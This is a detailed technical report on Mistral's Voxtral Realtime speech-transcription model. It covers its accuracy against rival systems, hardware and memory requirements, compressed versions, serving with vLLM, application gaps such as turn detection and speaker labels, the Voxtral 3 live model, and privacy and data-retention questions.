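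At the shorter wait, Voxtral is ahead in German, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, and level in French. At the longer wait, it beats Qwen3-ASR in every language except Arabic. The two teams may have scored the transcripts differently, so gaps of half a point mean little, but the German and Russian gaps are larger than that. R2T2 also had no extra training in these seven languages. Voxtral's Chinese results are no reason to rule it out when choosing an open model for live German in late 2026.

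*CoSE-E* (2026), a benchmark of workplace speech that mixes two languages, tested Mistral's 2025 model Voxtral Small without specifying the languages in advance. The WER was 4.9% on Spanish mixed with English, 6.0% on French with English and 8.1% on German with English. But Voxtral Small is an offline model with 24 billion parameters. Voxtral Realtime has far less audio to use after each switch between languages, so its error rate on such speech may be considerably higher.

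### Newer live systems

The clearest advance since February is similar accuracy with less delay. X2Streaming-ASR, which has no fixed delay, had error rates of 2.20% and 5.50% on the two parts of LibriSpeech, almost the same as the 2.08% and 5.54% Mistral reports for Voxtral with a 480-millisecond delay. X2Streaming-ASR's average delay after a word was under 0.1 seconds, though it handles only Chinese and English.

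Offline models have also become more practical for live use. *Decode Early, Verify Late* (2026) describes a method that drafts a transcript during speech and checks it later. With five offline models, the final WER stayed within 0.13 points of ordinary offline transcription, and the final text arrived 1.5 to 7.3 times sooner. The method suits a voice assistant that needs one reliable transcript at the end of a request better than a program that acts on each word immediately.

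Meetings remain difficult even for recent commercial systems. *VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming Technical Report* (2026) compares a live model from Microsoft with several APIs on four meeting benchmarks and a multilingual set of conversations. The average error rate was 24.7% for Microsoft's model, 25.2% for Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live, and 41.4% for Scribe v2 Realtime. Scribe had nevertheless been slightly more accurate than Voxtral in February on FLEURS, which consists of read sentences.

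### Voxtral 3

Mistral's headline accuracy figures for Voxtral 3 are for offline models. They are FLEURS averages over 45 languages, measured with the language specified:

| Offline system | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | 4.0% |
| Microsoft AI Transcribe 2 | 4.0% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 4.5% |
| Scribe v2 | 4.9% |
| GPT Transcribe | 5.6% |
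| Whisper large-v3 | 14.9% |

The French site Le Recul checked the launch claims against independent measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It concluded that the progress was real but that several of Mistral's claimed first places were less clear than the announcement implied. In the table, for example, Mistral's best model only ties with Microsoft's.

In its technical account of Voxtral 3, Mistral attributes some of the larger model's advantage to the language model it started from. Bigger language models did better on the names of medicines, places and well-known people, where knowing a name exists helps the system recognise it. The Mini version lacks this advantage because it starts from Ministral 3B, as Voxtral Realtime does.

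The table's offline error rates don't apply to the live model, Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime 3, which is a separate model and, like Voxtral Realtime, has a causal encoder and an adjustable delay. In the February generation, the live model's error rate on FLEURS at a 480-millisecond delay was 2.8 points higher than the offline model's. The same gap would put the new live model at about 7% over the 45 languages, but this is an extrapolation. The 7% also wouldn't be directly comparable with Voxtral Realtime's 8.72%, which covers only 13 languages.

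## What hardware and software does it need?

Voxtral Realtime needs about 9 GB of memory for its weights alone, and a processor that can run the decoder 12.5 times a second while someone is talking. Mistral recommends a graphics card (GPU) with at least 16 GB of memory, but a powerful Mac can also keep up. Independent developers have compressed the model to 2.5 GB but haven't published measurements from a phone or a watch.

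### Memory

The weights file on Mistral's download page is 8.86 GB because Mistral stores each of the 4.4 billion weights in BF16, a format that takes two bytes per number. The page has two copies of the weights, for use with different programs, so anyone who downloads the whole folder gets 17.7 GB but needs only half of it.

A running model also needs a KV cache, which keeps intermediate results from earlier steps so that attention doesn't have to recompute them. antirez, whose real name is Salvatore Sanfilippo, lists what his C program takes up on a Mac's GPU:

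| Part | Memory |
|---|---|
| Weights | 8.4 GB |
| Decoder's KV cache, when full | 1.8 GB |
| Working memory | 0.2 GB |
| Total | 10.4 GB |

The cache grows by roughly 165 MB per minute of audio until the decoder's window is full, after about 11 minutes. The combined size of the weights and cache explains why Mistral asks for 16 GB of GPU memory. A 12 GB card would have little to spare, and an 8 GB card can't even hold the weights.

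Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes the weights less precise. TrevorJS's *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime Q4 GGUF* is a 4-bit version for a program written in Rust. It packs 32 weights into 18 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight, and the file is about 2.5 GB. T0mSIlver's *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime* is a similar version for MLX, Apple's machine learning library, and uses 4.52 bits per weight. Its size is listed as 2.3 GB, which is in binary gigabytes and equals about 2.5 GB.

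Some compressed versions are larger. PyTorch, whose ExecuTorch software runs models on users' own devices, reports 5 to 6 GB for its 4-bit version, down from 20 GB. The 20 GB figure suggests that the uncompressed model used four bytes per weight instead of two. PyTorch doesn't explain why its 4-bit version is twice the size of the other 4-bit files, but some parts of the model are probably stored at higher precision.

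### Keeping up with the speaker

The decoder takes one step for every 80 milliseconds of sound, so a device has to complete 12.5 steps a second and run the encoder in the same time. Mistral says in its model card that the model can produce more than 12.5 tokens a second on "minimal hardware", but doesn't name a device.

For a single user, reading data from memory often limits speed more than calculation does. Each step uses almost all of the decoder's weights, which take up 6.8 GB in BF16. Reading them 12.5 times a second requires 85 GB/s of memory bandwidth, or about 110 GB/s if the encoder also runs once per frame. The Apple M3 Max chip that antirez used can read 400 GB/s, so a decoder step takes at least 17 milliseconds. He measured 23.5 milliseconds on short clips, not far above that limit. A 4-bit version reads about a quarter as much data, so compression can make the model faster as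 well as smaller.

If a device needs 1.5 seconds to process each second of audio, the transcript falls 30 seconds behind after one minute and five minutes behind after ten. Choosing a longer delay doesn't help, because the decoder takes the same number of steps at every setting.

If transcription falls behind live speech, the software has to let the backlog grow or throw some audio away. In that case, antirez's program prints a warning and skips ahead. The transcript stays current but omits anything said in the skipped audio.

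### Measured speeds

Few of the people who adapted the model have published timings. younghan-meta, in *Voxtral-Mini-4B-Realtime-2602-ExecuTorch-Metal*, gives some for ExecuTorch on a Mac, without naming the Mac. TrevorJS used a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from NVIDIA. In this table, a speed above 1 means that the device processes sound faster than people produce it:

| Device | Software | Weights | Speed |
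|---|---|---|---|
| M3 Max, GPU | antirez | 16-bit | 2.2 |
| M3 Max, CPU only | antirez | 16-bit | 0.16 |
| DGX Spark | TrevorJS | 4-bit | 2.4 |
| DGX Spark | TrevorJS | 16-bit | 0.65 |
| DGX Spark, in a web browser | TrevorJS | 4-bit | 0.07 |
| Unnamed Mac, GPU | younghan-meta | 4-bit | 1.2 |

The speeds for the M3 Max combine antirez's separate timings for the encoder and decoder. His own figure for the GPU, about 2.5, covers only the decoder.

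Speed depends on the software as much as the machine. With 16-bit weights, antirez's program is comfortably fast enough for live use on a Mac, while TrevorJS's is too slow on the DGX Spark. TrevorJS also reports 19.4 tokens a second for the 4-bit version and 4.6 for the 16-bit one, but these figures aren't comparable with the 12.5 that live use requires. They imply only about 108 tokens for a 16-second clip that has 200 frames, so the count must leave out many of the decoder's steps. The table is based on total processing times, which don't have this problem.

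The ExecuTorch version has the smallest margin of those that keep up with live speech. It ran at 16.2 steps a second on 20 seconds of audio from a file, so a busy computer or a hot laptop could push it below the required 12.5.

antirez's timings raise a question about long recordings. A decoder step took 23.5 milliseconds in short clips but an average of 31.6 over a 60-second clip, because each step has to search a longer cache. If steps kept slowing down at that rate, they would take more than 80 milliseconds after three or four minutes. Two measurements are too few to establish this, and he gives none for longer recordings.

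By default, antirez's program collects two seconds of sound before it runs the encoder, so text can appear up to two seconds later than the model's delay setting suggests. Users can shorten this interval, but that takes more computation because each run of the encoder has a fixed overhead of about 50 milliseconds. For a one-minute clip, the encoder took 2.9 seconds in total when it had all the audio at once and 15.8 seconds when it ran every tenth of a second. antirez recommends intervals of one to two seconds, which would remove most of the benefit of Voxtral Realtime's half-second delay.

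### Laptops, phones and watches

Mistral's card describes the model as "optimized for on-device deployment". That suggests laptops and phones, and perhaps even watches.

Among laptops, only powerful ones can run the model fast enough for live transcription. Users on the technology forum Hacker News tried antirez's program soon after its release and had mixed results. One got very slow transcription on a MacBook with an M1 Max chip and 64 GB of memory. On a 16 GB M3 MacBook Pro, where the model shares memory with everything else, the program hung or was too slow. A Linux user waited almost 20 minutes for the transcript of an 11-second clip. These are anecdotes about early software, but the Linux result is to be expected because the program uses a GPU only on Macs.

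antirez himself wrote in the same discussion that the model "is too big for local inference". He considered the medium-sized version of Whisper a better deal in many settings, even though it is noticeably less accurate and has no true live mode. His own timings show that an expensive Mac can run Voxtral Realtime live. But he also had in mind rented servers without a GPU, and for those he is clearly right.

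Mac users can choose from several compressed versions. The program *voxmlx* uses a 6-bit version by default. For 4-bit weights, iris-sfg's *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime 4bit (float16)* recommends different files for different chips. M1 and M2 chips can't calculate directly in BF16, so they run faster when the uncompressed numbers are in float16, another 16-bit format. M3 and M4 chips run equally fast with either format. mlx-community's *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime* describes an MLX version with full 16-bit weights, but it repeats Mistral's error rates and includes no speed or memory measurements. The page for the version in ONNX, a format that many programs can read, also lacks these measurements and just repeats Mistral's model card.

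The evidence that it runs on phones is much weaker. PyTorch lists Voxtral Realtime as working on Linux, macOS and Windows, but does not list Android. For Android, PyTorch offers apps that use Whisper and NVIDIA's Parakeet, a transcription model with 0.6 billion parameters, and demonstrates the Parakeet app on a Samsung Galaxy S24.

Developers could try the MLX code for Swift, Apple's programming language, on iPhones. *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime* gives an example that uses the 4-bit weights, but no results from a phone. A 2.5 GB model would fit into the memory of many recent phones, and reading it 12.5 times a second would require about 31 GB/s of memory bandwidth, which the best of them can probably manage. The code's developers haven't tested whether a phone could do this for an hour without overheating or draining its battery.

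Running Voxtral Realtime on a smartwatch isn't realistic, because watches have typically had one or two gigabytes of memory, which is less than the 4-bit weights need. A watch could instead record speech and send it to a phone or computer running the model.

### What compression does to accuracy

TrevorJS reports a word error rate of 8.49% for the 4-bit version on the English part of FLEURS, 73% higher than the 4.90% Mistral reports for the original. Other people's results for the uncompressed model suggest that this comparison is a misleading measure of how many errors compression adds.

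*Voxtral-Mini-4B-Realtime, FP8 dynamic (Round 2)* describes an entry to the Resilient AI Challenge, a competition that ranks compressed models by the energy they use. Before compressing the model, the entrant tested it on the same English benchmark and got an error rate of 8.90%, slightly higher than TrevorJS's result with 4-bit weights. Differences in scoring rules or test conditions can evidently produce a four-point gap even without compression. Measuring how many errors 4-bit weights add would require testing the 4-bit and uncompressed versions with the same software and scoring, which TrevorJS doesn't report doing.

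The competition entry did make a fair comparison, but for 8-bit weights. It uses FP8, an 8-bit number format, for most of the decoder's weights and leaves the encoder, the adapter and the decoder's output layer at 16 bits. vLLM makes the conversion when it starts, so users download the original file. The entrant tested all 13 languages on FLEURS and Common Voice. These are the averages of the published results:

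| | 16-bit | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, FLEURS | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Error rate, Common Voice | 18.2% | 18.6% |
| Energy for the whole test | 571 Wh | 515 Wh |
| Time for the whole test | 3.8 hours | 4.4 hours |

The averages barely differ, so 8-bit weights seem to reduce accuracy very little. Results for single languages are less reliable. With 8-bit weights, the Japanese error rate on Common Voice fell from 25.4% to 21.5% and the Chinese rate rose from 27.0% to 30.1%, and it's hard to see why rounding the weights would improve Japanese transcripts. The tests were also small. The server produced about 292,000 tokens in the 16-bit run, and at 80 milliseconds each, that is only about 15 minutes of audio per language on each benchmark. Some of the absolute error rates are odd too. The uncompressed model's character error rate on FLEURS in Chinese was 51%, compared with 10% in Mistral's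 test, so something in the entrant's setup must have been different.

The compressed FP8 model took 15% longer but used almost 10% less energy, because average power use, including the CPU's share, fell from about 149 watts to 117. It also produced 4% more tokens, which explains only part of the slowdown. These are the entrant's own measurements on an RTX 4090, a card for gaming PCs. The competition used an NVIDIA L4, a smaller card for data centres, so the energy saving there may be different.

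More compression did not save more energy. MXFP8, another 8-bit format, shrank the loaded weights from 9.1 GB to 5.6 GB, but the test took 5.8 hours and used only 4% less energy. The entrant also tried two methods for 4-bit weights, but one crashed in the encoder and the other produced a file that vLLM couldn't load. People who want 4-bit weights have therefore had to use programs such as TrevorJS's or the MLX versions, which are better suited to one user than to a busy server.

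A second FP8 entry has an option to compress the encoder too, on the grounds that the encoder runs on every piece of audio and uses most of the energy. The entry gives no measurements of errors or energy, and the energy claim needs evidence because the decoder also runs on every frame and has more than three times as many weights.

### Serving the model with vLLM

At release, Mistral supported the model only in vLLM, which it recommends for production use. It listed the versions by antirez, TrevorJS (TrevorS on GitHub) and others as untested community contributions. antirez objected that Mistral limited the model's reach by not publishing a simple, self-contained program showing how to run it, and he wrote one in Python alongside his C version. Hugging Face's Transformers library added support later.

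Servers for language models usually can't take in sound while they return text, so engineers from Meta, Mistral and the vLLM project added this ability to vLLM just before the model's release. According to vLLM's description and Mistral's technical report, a session works like this:

1. The user's program, called the client, opens a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and carries messages both ways. It then tells the server which model to use.
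2. The client sends sound in small pieces, as 16,000 measurements a second of two bytes each. Converted to text characters for sending, this comes to about 43 kilobytes a second, which an ordinary internet connection can easily carry.
3. The server creates an "anchor request" from the first audio and the silence that precedes it. This request stays open for the whole session and keeps its KV cache.
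4. For every further 80 milliseconds of sound, the server adds the new audio and the decoder's last token to the request. It reuses the cached results, so it only has to process the new frame.
5. The server sends any new text to the client immediately. After the client marks the end of the audio, the server returns the complete transcript.

vLLM calls these requests resumable. Without them, the server would have to process the whole recording again whenever new sound arrived, as Whisper-Streaming does with its buffer. Collecting sound and computing also overlap. While the server waits for the next 80 milliseconds of audio, it runs the decoder on the previous frame, so a step that takes 30 milliseconds delays the text by 30 milliseconds and the delay doesn't build up.

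Supporting the model in vLLM was harder because its encoder and decoder each have their own KV cache. The encoder's cache gains 50 entries a second and the decoder's gains 12.5. vLLM divides cache memory into blocks and is designed for caches that all grow by one entry per step, but the encoder adds four entries for each one the decoder adds. Mistral therefore made the encoder's blocks four times as long. If a decoder block holds 16 entries, the matching encoder block holds 64, and both cover 1.28 seconds of sound. This lets the two caches share one pool of memory and one numbering system.

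Two days after the model's release, Red Hat (2026) published instructions for running it in vLLM. They use a preview version of Red Hat's own server software, which the company offered for experiments only. Red Hat asks for a Linux machine and an NVIDIA GPU with at least 16 GB. The sample clients from Red Hat and vLLM send a whole audio file before they read any of the transcript, so they are useful for checking that the server works but not for judging how long a live user would wait.

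### How many people can share one server?

*Voxtral Realtime* claims "high throughput" for this system but doesn't give a number of simultaneous users. Red Hat's instructions configure the server to accept at most 16 sessions at once, but Red Hat doesn't report whether the server keeps up with 16 people talking.

The closest thing to a measurement of how many live users a server can handle is the model's speed on the Open ASR Leaderboard, which Codesota lists as 93.3. This figure is doubtful because Codesota prints it as a percentage, which makes no sense for a speed. If it is right, the model processed 93 seconds of audio per second of computing, which ranked it 47th out of 50 systems. A server with 93 live users has to process audio at the same rate and also finish every frame on time, so it could probably serve fewer than 93. By comparison, Kyutai reports 400 live streams on one H100 for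 its model.

Memory may be the tighter limit on smaller cards. Red Hat lets vLLM use 90% of the GPU's memory, which is 14.4 GB on a 16 GB card. The weights leave about 5.6 GB of that, and three full caches of the size antirez gives would nearly fill it. vLLM may store its caches more compactly, but a 16 GB card is still likely to run out of memory with a handful of simultaneous sessions longer than 11 minutes. A service for dozens of users will probably need a larger card and its own load test. Raising the number of tokens vLLM processes together lets the server handle more audio overall but makes each user wait longer.

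### Session limits and known faults

In vLLM, users set the delay (up to 1,200 milliseconds, or exactly 2,400) by editing a line in tekken.json, a file that comes with the weights. The setting therefore seems to apply to the whole server, so an operator who wants fast text for a voice assistant and accurate text for subtitles may have to run two copies of the model. The MLX version lets users choose the delay for each transcription.

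Operators whose sessions will be shorter than vLLM's default limit of about 2.9 hours can lower the limit to save some memory. Red Hat and the FP8 entrant both set it to 45,000 steps, or one hour.

Long sessions may fail before they reach the limit. vLLM's guide to the model warns of hangs and crashes, which it links to a fault in removing old entries from the encoder's cache and another that occurs when the encoder handles several sessions at once. The guide recommends restarting sessions periodically. A restart clears the decoder's memory of earlier names and topics, and restarting mid-sentence could lose words, so it's best to restart during a pause.

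vLLM's developers have since limited the damage from one type of failure. The decoder needs audio at every step, and if the audio was missing, the whole server could crash and end every user's session. This could happen because a user disconnected, because a client sent an empty message, or because the GPU ran short of memory and the server removed audio data it still needed. According to the current documentation from vLLM, the server now substitutes zeros for the missing data and keeps running. vLLM's source code shows that it also logs a warning. Other users are unaffected, but the session with the missing audio may lose words, and the person speaking gets no sign of it unless the application checks for the warning.

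This change doesn't address hangs, and vLLM's guide still recommends the restarts. The guide also recommends vLLM 0.20.0 or later, but the FP8 entrant had to patch two files in version 0.22 before even the uncompressed model would run.

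## What can an application build on it, and what is missing?

Voxtral Realtime gives an application a running transcript and little else. That is enough for live subtitles, or for looking up a customer's order during a call. A voice agent, a program that holds a spoken conversation, also has to detect when the user has finished speaking, which the model can't do. It doesn't label speakers, accept a list of names or translate either.

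### How much delay each use allows

In its launch announcement, Mistral recommends a delay of 2.4 seconds for subtitles and 480 milliseconds for voice agents. It gives no figure for call centres or meetings.

The right delay for live subtitles depends on the audience. VentureBeat lists live subtitling among the uses for which even two seconds is too long, but a broadcaster whose subtitles lag by 2.4 seconds can delay the picture to match, so viewers don't notice. A deaf person following a conversation in the room can't delay it, and someone else may have replied by the time the text appears. A delay of 480 or 960 milliseconds, or Mistral's dual-delay display, would suit that person better.

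Stock described a call-centre use in which a customer's record appears on the operator's screen before the caller has finished complaining. Suppose a caller gives an order number 8 seconds into a 20-second complaint. With the delay set to 2.4 seconds, the number appears in the transcript about 11 seconds in, because measured waits are longer than the setting. That leaves about 9 seconds to find the order. A wrong digit would bring up the wrong order, so the longer, more accurate setting seems better here.

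In its model card, Mistral also suggests using the model for private meeting transcription. If people read the text only afterwards, the delay doesn't matter, and an offline model will usually be more accurate.

### A delay budget for a voice agent

A voice agent has much less time. Mistral's *Speech intelligence that passes the human test* describes a typical chain in which Voxtral Realtime transcribes the user's speech, a language model generates a response, and Voxtral TTS speaks it. The user waits for all three, for the network between them, and for the agent to detect that the user has stopped talking.

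Mistral says agents built with Voxtral 3 complete each turn in under a second, according to the software directory TrustList. This presumably means the agent starts to answer within a second, since most answers take longer than that to say. The figure covers the whole chain, so the time available for part of it has to be inferred from the total.

LiveKit makes software for voice agents. In an example configuration from its *Mistral STT plugin guide*, the agent waits for at least 400 milliseconds of silence before it treats a turn as finished.

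Transcription overlaps with this wait, because the microphone keeps sending sound during the silence. In the plumber example, the speaker finished at 830 milliseconds and the last piece of text came 690 milliseconds later. An agent can shorten that delay by "flushing" the audio, or requesting the rest of the transcript immediately, once it decides the speaker has stopped. After 400 milliseconds of silence, the decoder would have four steps left. If the software fills those steps with artificial silence, it can run them one after another without waiting for the microphone. At the speed antirez measured on a Mac, they take about 100 milliseconds.

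| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for silence | 400 ms | LiveKit's example |
| Finishing the transcript | About 100 ms | Four decoder steps on antirez's Mac |
| Language model, synthetic voice and network | Under 500 ms together | What remains of the second |
| Total | Under 1,000 ms | Mistral's claim for Voxtral 3 |

This budget is only a rough guide because it combines figures from different systems. If Mistral counts its one second from when the agent detects the end of the turn, the user waits another 400 milliseconds. Baseten, which hosts the model, also warns that the wait for the final text grows as more conversations share a GPU.

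Because of this overlap, doubling Voxtral Realtime's delay from 480 to 960 milliseconds would make the agent answer only about 140 milliseconds later on the same Mac, not the full 480. That is the time needed to run six more decoder steps after the flush. The transcript would be more accurate except for the last few words, which have no speech after them at either setting. The 140 milliseconds is calculated, not measured, but the longer delay is worth testing for developers who chose 480 milliseconds because Mistral recommends it for agents.

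### Knowing when someone has finished

Mistral's Voxtral 3 announcement opens with a sample conversation in which an agent asks a caller for a reference number and the caller answers, "4402... sorry, 4420 1187". An agent that treated the first pause as the end of the caller's turn would look up 4402 and talk over the correction.

Waiting longer would keep the agent from ending a turn too early, but would make it slow to reply after every sentence. LiveKit's *Solving end-of-turn detection* calls this problem one of the hardest in voice AI, because the agent has to decide at every pause whether the speaker has finished. AssemblyAI's *Turn detection* gives phone numbers as an example of what an agent may split if it ends a turn too early.

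Voxtral Realtime's output doesn't show whether a speaker has finished, because the decoder produces the symbol [P] between words as well as after the last one. A program could act after, say, ten [P] symbols in a row, but it would only be timing the silence.

Developers therefore add a separate component. The simplest is a voice activity detector, a small model that estimates whether audio contains speech. LiveKit's plugin for Voxtral Realtime runs one called Silero. When Silero detects that the user has stopped speaking, the plugin flushes the audio and passes the final transcript to the rest of the agent. Pipecat's guide to a similar plugin, *Mistral Speech-to-Text*, describes the same arrangement.

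A voice activity detector can't distinguish a finished sentence from a pause for thought. To do that, developers can add a turn detector, which also uses what the person said or how they said it. Vision Agents' *Mistral Voxtral* recommends pairing the model with the turn detector Smart Turn or Vogent. The detector LiveKit released in June 2026 processes the audio directly, so it doesn't have to wait for Voxtral's transcript. If a detector uses the transcript, the transcription delay postpones both the decision about whether the person has finished and the answer.

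A button avoids the problem. In Mistral's *Designing a speech-to-speech assistant*, a guide from April 2026, the user presses the right Shift key to start recording and again to stop. This is very reliable, but someone calling by telephone can't use it.

### Speaker labels, names and word times

Several websites attribute features of the batch model to Voxtral Realtime. *Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime*, a page from Opper, which resells access to AI models, lists speaker diarization (labelling who spoke when), context biasing (giving the system names or terms to spell correctly) and word-level timestamps. A second Opper page also lists timestamps. Best AI Tools' *Mistral AI launches Voxtral Transcribe 2 with real time speech recognition* (2026) says that both models provide clear speaker labels.

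Mistral's documentation contradicts them. Its *Speech Transcription* lists all three functions under Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 and none under Voxtral Realtime. Mistral's page on live transcription says that the realtime mode and the "diarize" setting are incompatible, so developers have to choose one. LiveKit's guide confirms that realtime models before Voxtral 3 have neither diarization nor context biasing.

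Mistral's announcement probably caused some of the confusion. Its feature list is correct, but in the section on uses, Mistral promises live call transcription with speaker labels, and live subtitles with context biasing for names. No model in the February release could do either. In one of the uses Stock described to VentureBeat, technicians would call out observations while inspecting noisy machinery, and get timestamped notes showing who said what, with the technical terms spelled correctly. That use also needs the batch model.

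Voxtral Realtime doesn't label speakers. In a call centre, this is easy to work around if the telephone system keeps the caller and the operator on separate channels. The application can open one Voxtral stream for each, which doubles the processing. It is much harder with one microphone in a meeting room. A separate diarization program might report that speaker 2 talked from 12.1 to 15.4 seconds, but Voxtral doesn't provide word times, so the application can't tell which words to assign to that person. If the labels can wait, the easiest solution is to record the meeting and run a batch model such as V2 on it afterwards, although Mistral notes that V2 typically transcribes only one speaker when people talk at once.

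**Names and terms.** V2 accepts up to 100 words or phrases to guide its spelling, although Mistral optimized this for English and calls it experimental in other languages. With Voxtral Realtime, an application has to correct names after transcription, for instance by comparing them with a customer list. People who run the open model can also see and change the decoder's scores, so a program could raise the scores of tokens that spell the expected names. A small change would have been enough to prevent antirez's "VoxTroll", but raising the scores too much would make the expected names appear where nobody had said them.

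**Word times.** Mistral AI's sample programs for live transcription receive pieces of text without times. Anyone running the open model can estimate when a word ended from the step at which [W] appeared:

end of word ≈ (step of [W] − delay in frames) × 80 ms.

For "plumber", this gives (17 − 6) × 80 = 880 milliseconds, and the word actually ended at 830. Errors will often be larger than this, because the decoder doesn't follow its schedule exactly. The estimate should be good enough for jumping to a passage in a recording, but not for deciding who said a short word when two people speak in quick succession.

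Developers can't tell Voxtral Realtime which language to expect, a fourth gap that resellers' lists don't mention. LiveKit's plugin has a language setting that works with the batch models and Voxtral 3's live model. The same setting has no effect in Pipecat's plugin, which uses the February model by default. Voxtral Realtime has to identify the language from the audio, even if an application serves only Dutch speakers.

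### Why people thought it could translate

Voxtral Realtime can't translate. If someone speaks French, it writes French, and it has no setting for a different output language. WIRED's headline on the February release announced an "Ultra-Fast Translation Model", and the article said that both new models could translate between 13 languages, but neither can.

The mistake is understandable because the original Voxtral models of July 2025 did translate speech, as the headline of Slator's *Mistral Debuts Open-Source Voxtral for AI Speech Translation and Transcription* indicates. Stock also discussed translation in interviews, but as a future application. He told VentureBeat that the model was "laying the groundwork" for it, and told WIRED, "I think this problem will be solved in 2026."

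To translate speech, an application built on Voxtral Realtime also needs a language model, and a synthetic voice if users want to hear the result. VentureBeat's comparison with Google's latest translation model is therefore misleading. It said that Google's model had a two-second delay, ten times that of Voxtral Realtime, but Google's figure is for translating speech, while Mistral's 200 milliseconds is a delay setting for transcribing the original words.

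By November 2026, Mistral was offering live translation as a chain of Voxtral Realtime, a language model and Voxtral TTS. Mistral says on its speech page that the chain can preserve the speaker's voice and accent, but gives no delay or error rate. Voxtral 3 didn't include a translation model either. According to Mistral's *Voice* documentation for that generation, three of its four models turn speech into text and the fourth turns text into speech.

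Mistral has the parts for live translation, but by early December it hadn't shown that it had solved the problem. Stock told VentureBeat that live translation needs minimal latency to build empathy, and gave a one-second lag between a speaker's face and words as an example of what to avoid. Based on the delays measured in *Look Less, Hear Better*, transcription alone may take that long at the recommended setting.

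Word order makes the standard impossible to meet in some sentences, however fast the models are. In German, "Ich habe den Termin am Donnerstag abgesagt" means "I cancelled Thursday's appointment", but changing the last word to "bestätigt" would change "cancelled" to "confirmed". An English translation needs that verb near the start, so the system has to wait for the end of the German sentence or guess.

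### What Voxtral 3's live model added

Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime 3, released in October 2026, fills most of the gaps. According to TrustList, Mistral says the model supports more than 40 languages with a latency of under 500 milliseconds.

| | Voxtral Realtime | Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 13 | More than 40 |
| End-of-turn detection | No | Yes |
| Speaker labels | No | Yes, but not together with turn detection |
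| Context biasing | No | Yes |
| Language set in advance | No | Yes |
| Delay settings | 80 to 1,200 ms, or 2,400 ms | 80 to 1,200 ms, or 2,400 ms |
| Downloadable weights | Yes | No |

In its technical account of December 2026, Mistral describes an architecture similar to Voxtral Realtime's. The main addition is a separate output head for detecting the end of a turn. A head is the last part of a neural network and converts the network's internal numbers into a prediction. Voxtral Realtime has one head, which scores the possible text tokens. The new head uses both sound and meaning to estimate whether the person is still speaking, and the software converts its estimates into end-of-turn signals. This lets the model distinguish a pause within a turn from the silence at its end, although both would produce [P] in the text.

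Developers can still adjust the timing. In LiveKit's example, the agent waits for at least 400 milliseconds of silence and ends the turn after at most 1.5 seconds. If the other stages took as long as in the budget above, a caller whose turn ended at that limit would wait about two seconds for an answer.

In *Voice agent pacing needs more than silence timers*, the developer Andrew O'Shei (2026) considers the change necessary but sees a new risk in it. He points out that a silence timer is at least predictable, whereas a model that makes a wrong prediction can interrupt a user just before an important detail. Callers can learn to avoid long pauses, but they can't easily learn what leads a model to predict that a sentence is over.

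According to LiveKit, requesting both speaker labels and turn detection produces an error, so agents that use labels to tell several people apart need a separate voice activity detector, as they did with the February model. The model also restarts its speaker numbering after every flush. The person labelled speaker 1 in one turn may be speaker 2 in the next, and the application has to work out that they are the same person.

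Bartlett found no Voxtral 3 weights to download, so developers who want to run the model themselves can't use the new functions. They have to combine Voxtral Realtime with a separate turn detector, and they can label speakers live only if each speaker has a separate microphone or channel.

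## Does running it locally keep speech private in medicine, finance and government?

Running Voxtral Realtime on its own computers lets a hospital, bank or ministry transcribe speech without sending it to Mistral or anyone else. The organisation still needs the right to record people, and it has to protect the transcript and check it for mistakes.

### Mistral's case

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science operations, told VentureBeat that people want their voice and its transcript to "stay close to where you are", on a laptop, phone or smartwatch. He said Mistral's model makes this possible because it has only 4 billion parameters. OODA Loop's *Mistral surcharges voice AI with new models* quotes another interview, in which he said the release proved that state-of-the-art transcription can run locally "without compromising accuracy or speed".

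That goes too far, because V2, the batch model and the more accurate of that day's two releases, isn't available for download. VentureBeat also wrote that both models run entirely on a smartphone or laptop, but outsiders can't check this for V2, and the evidence that Voxtral Realtime runs on phones is weak.

Mistral worded its legal claim more carefully. It says in the announcement that customers can use either model in compliance with the GDPR and HIPAA if they install it on their own premises or in a "private cloud". The GDPR is the EU's data protection law, and HIPAA is the US law on the privacy of health information. The claim covers only installations that the customer controls, not Mistral's API. It is true, but equally true of Whisper or any other model that an organisation can install itself.

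### Who receives the audio?

The answer depends on where the model runs. An organisation's "own" servers may also be rented ones, which makes a legal difference:

| Where the model runs | Who receives the audio | Who could keep it | US contract needed for patients' speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the user's device | Nobody else | The user, or anyone who gets into the device | None for transcription |
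| On the organisation's servers | The organisation | The organisation | None, unless outside contractors have access |
| On rented cloud servers | The organisation and the cloud company | Both | With the cloud company |
| On Mistral's servers, through the API | Mistral and its subcontractors | Mistral, for 30 days by default | With Mistral |

The first row assumes a computer that is fast enough and an app that doesn't upload anything. LeadingAge's *HHS Releases Guidance on Audio-Only Telehealth Services* describes an example from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), in which a physical therapist's phone app stores recordings or transcripts in the developer's cloud. The developer would receive the patient's information even if the app ran Voxtral Realtime on the phone. A voice agent has the same problem if it transcribes locally and then sends the text to a language model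 in the cloud.

Mistral may still learn who has the model, though that doesn't give it any of their audio. According to Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company collects the usernames and email addresses of people who download its models from Hugging Face.

### What Mistral may do with audio sent to its API

Since May 2024, Mistral has kept API customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days to look for abuse, as Open Terms Archive's *Mistral AI retains API prompts and outputs for 30 days* (2024) recorded. In October 2026, the German site KIberblick also reported a 30-day retention period.

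Customers can ask for zero data retention, under which Mistral keeps data only as long as it needs to produce the output. They must give a legitimate reason, and Mistral may refuse. Mistral AI's *Zero data retention* lists speech transcription as a covered service but has no separate entry for live transcription, so customers would need to ask Mistral whether Voxtral Realtime is covered.

Mistral's position on training is harder to establish because the wording changed during 2026. The 2025 privacy policy ruled out training on data from the paid API, and Mistral AI's documentation page *Privacy* ruled it out for the API in general. Mistral removed the paid API exclusion from the policy in July, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

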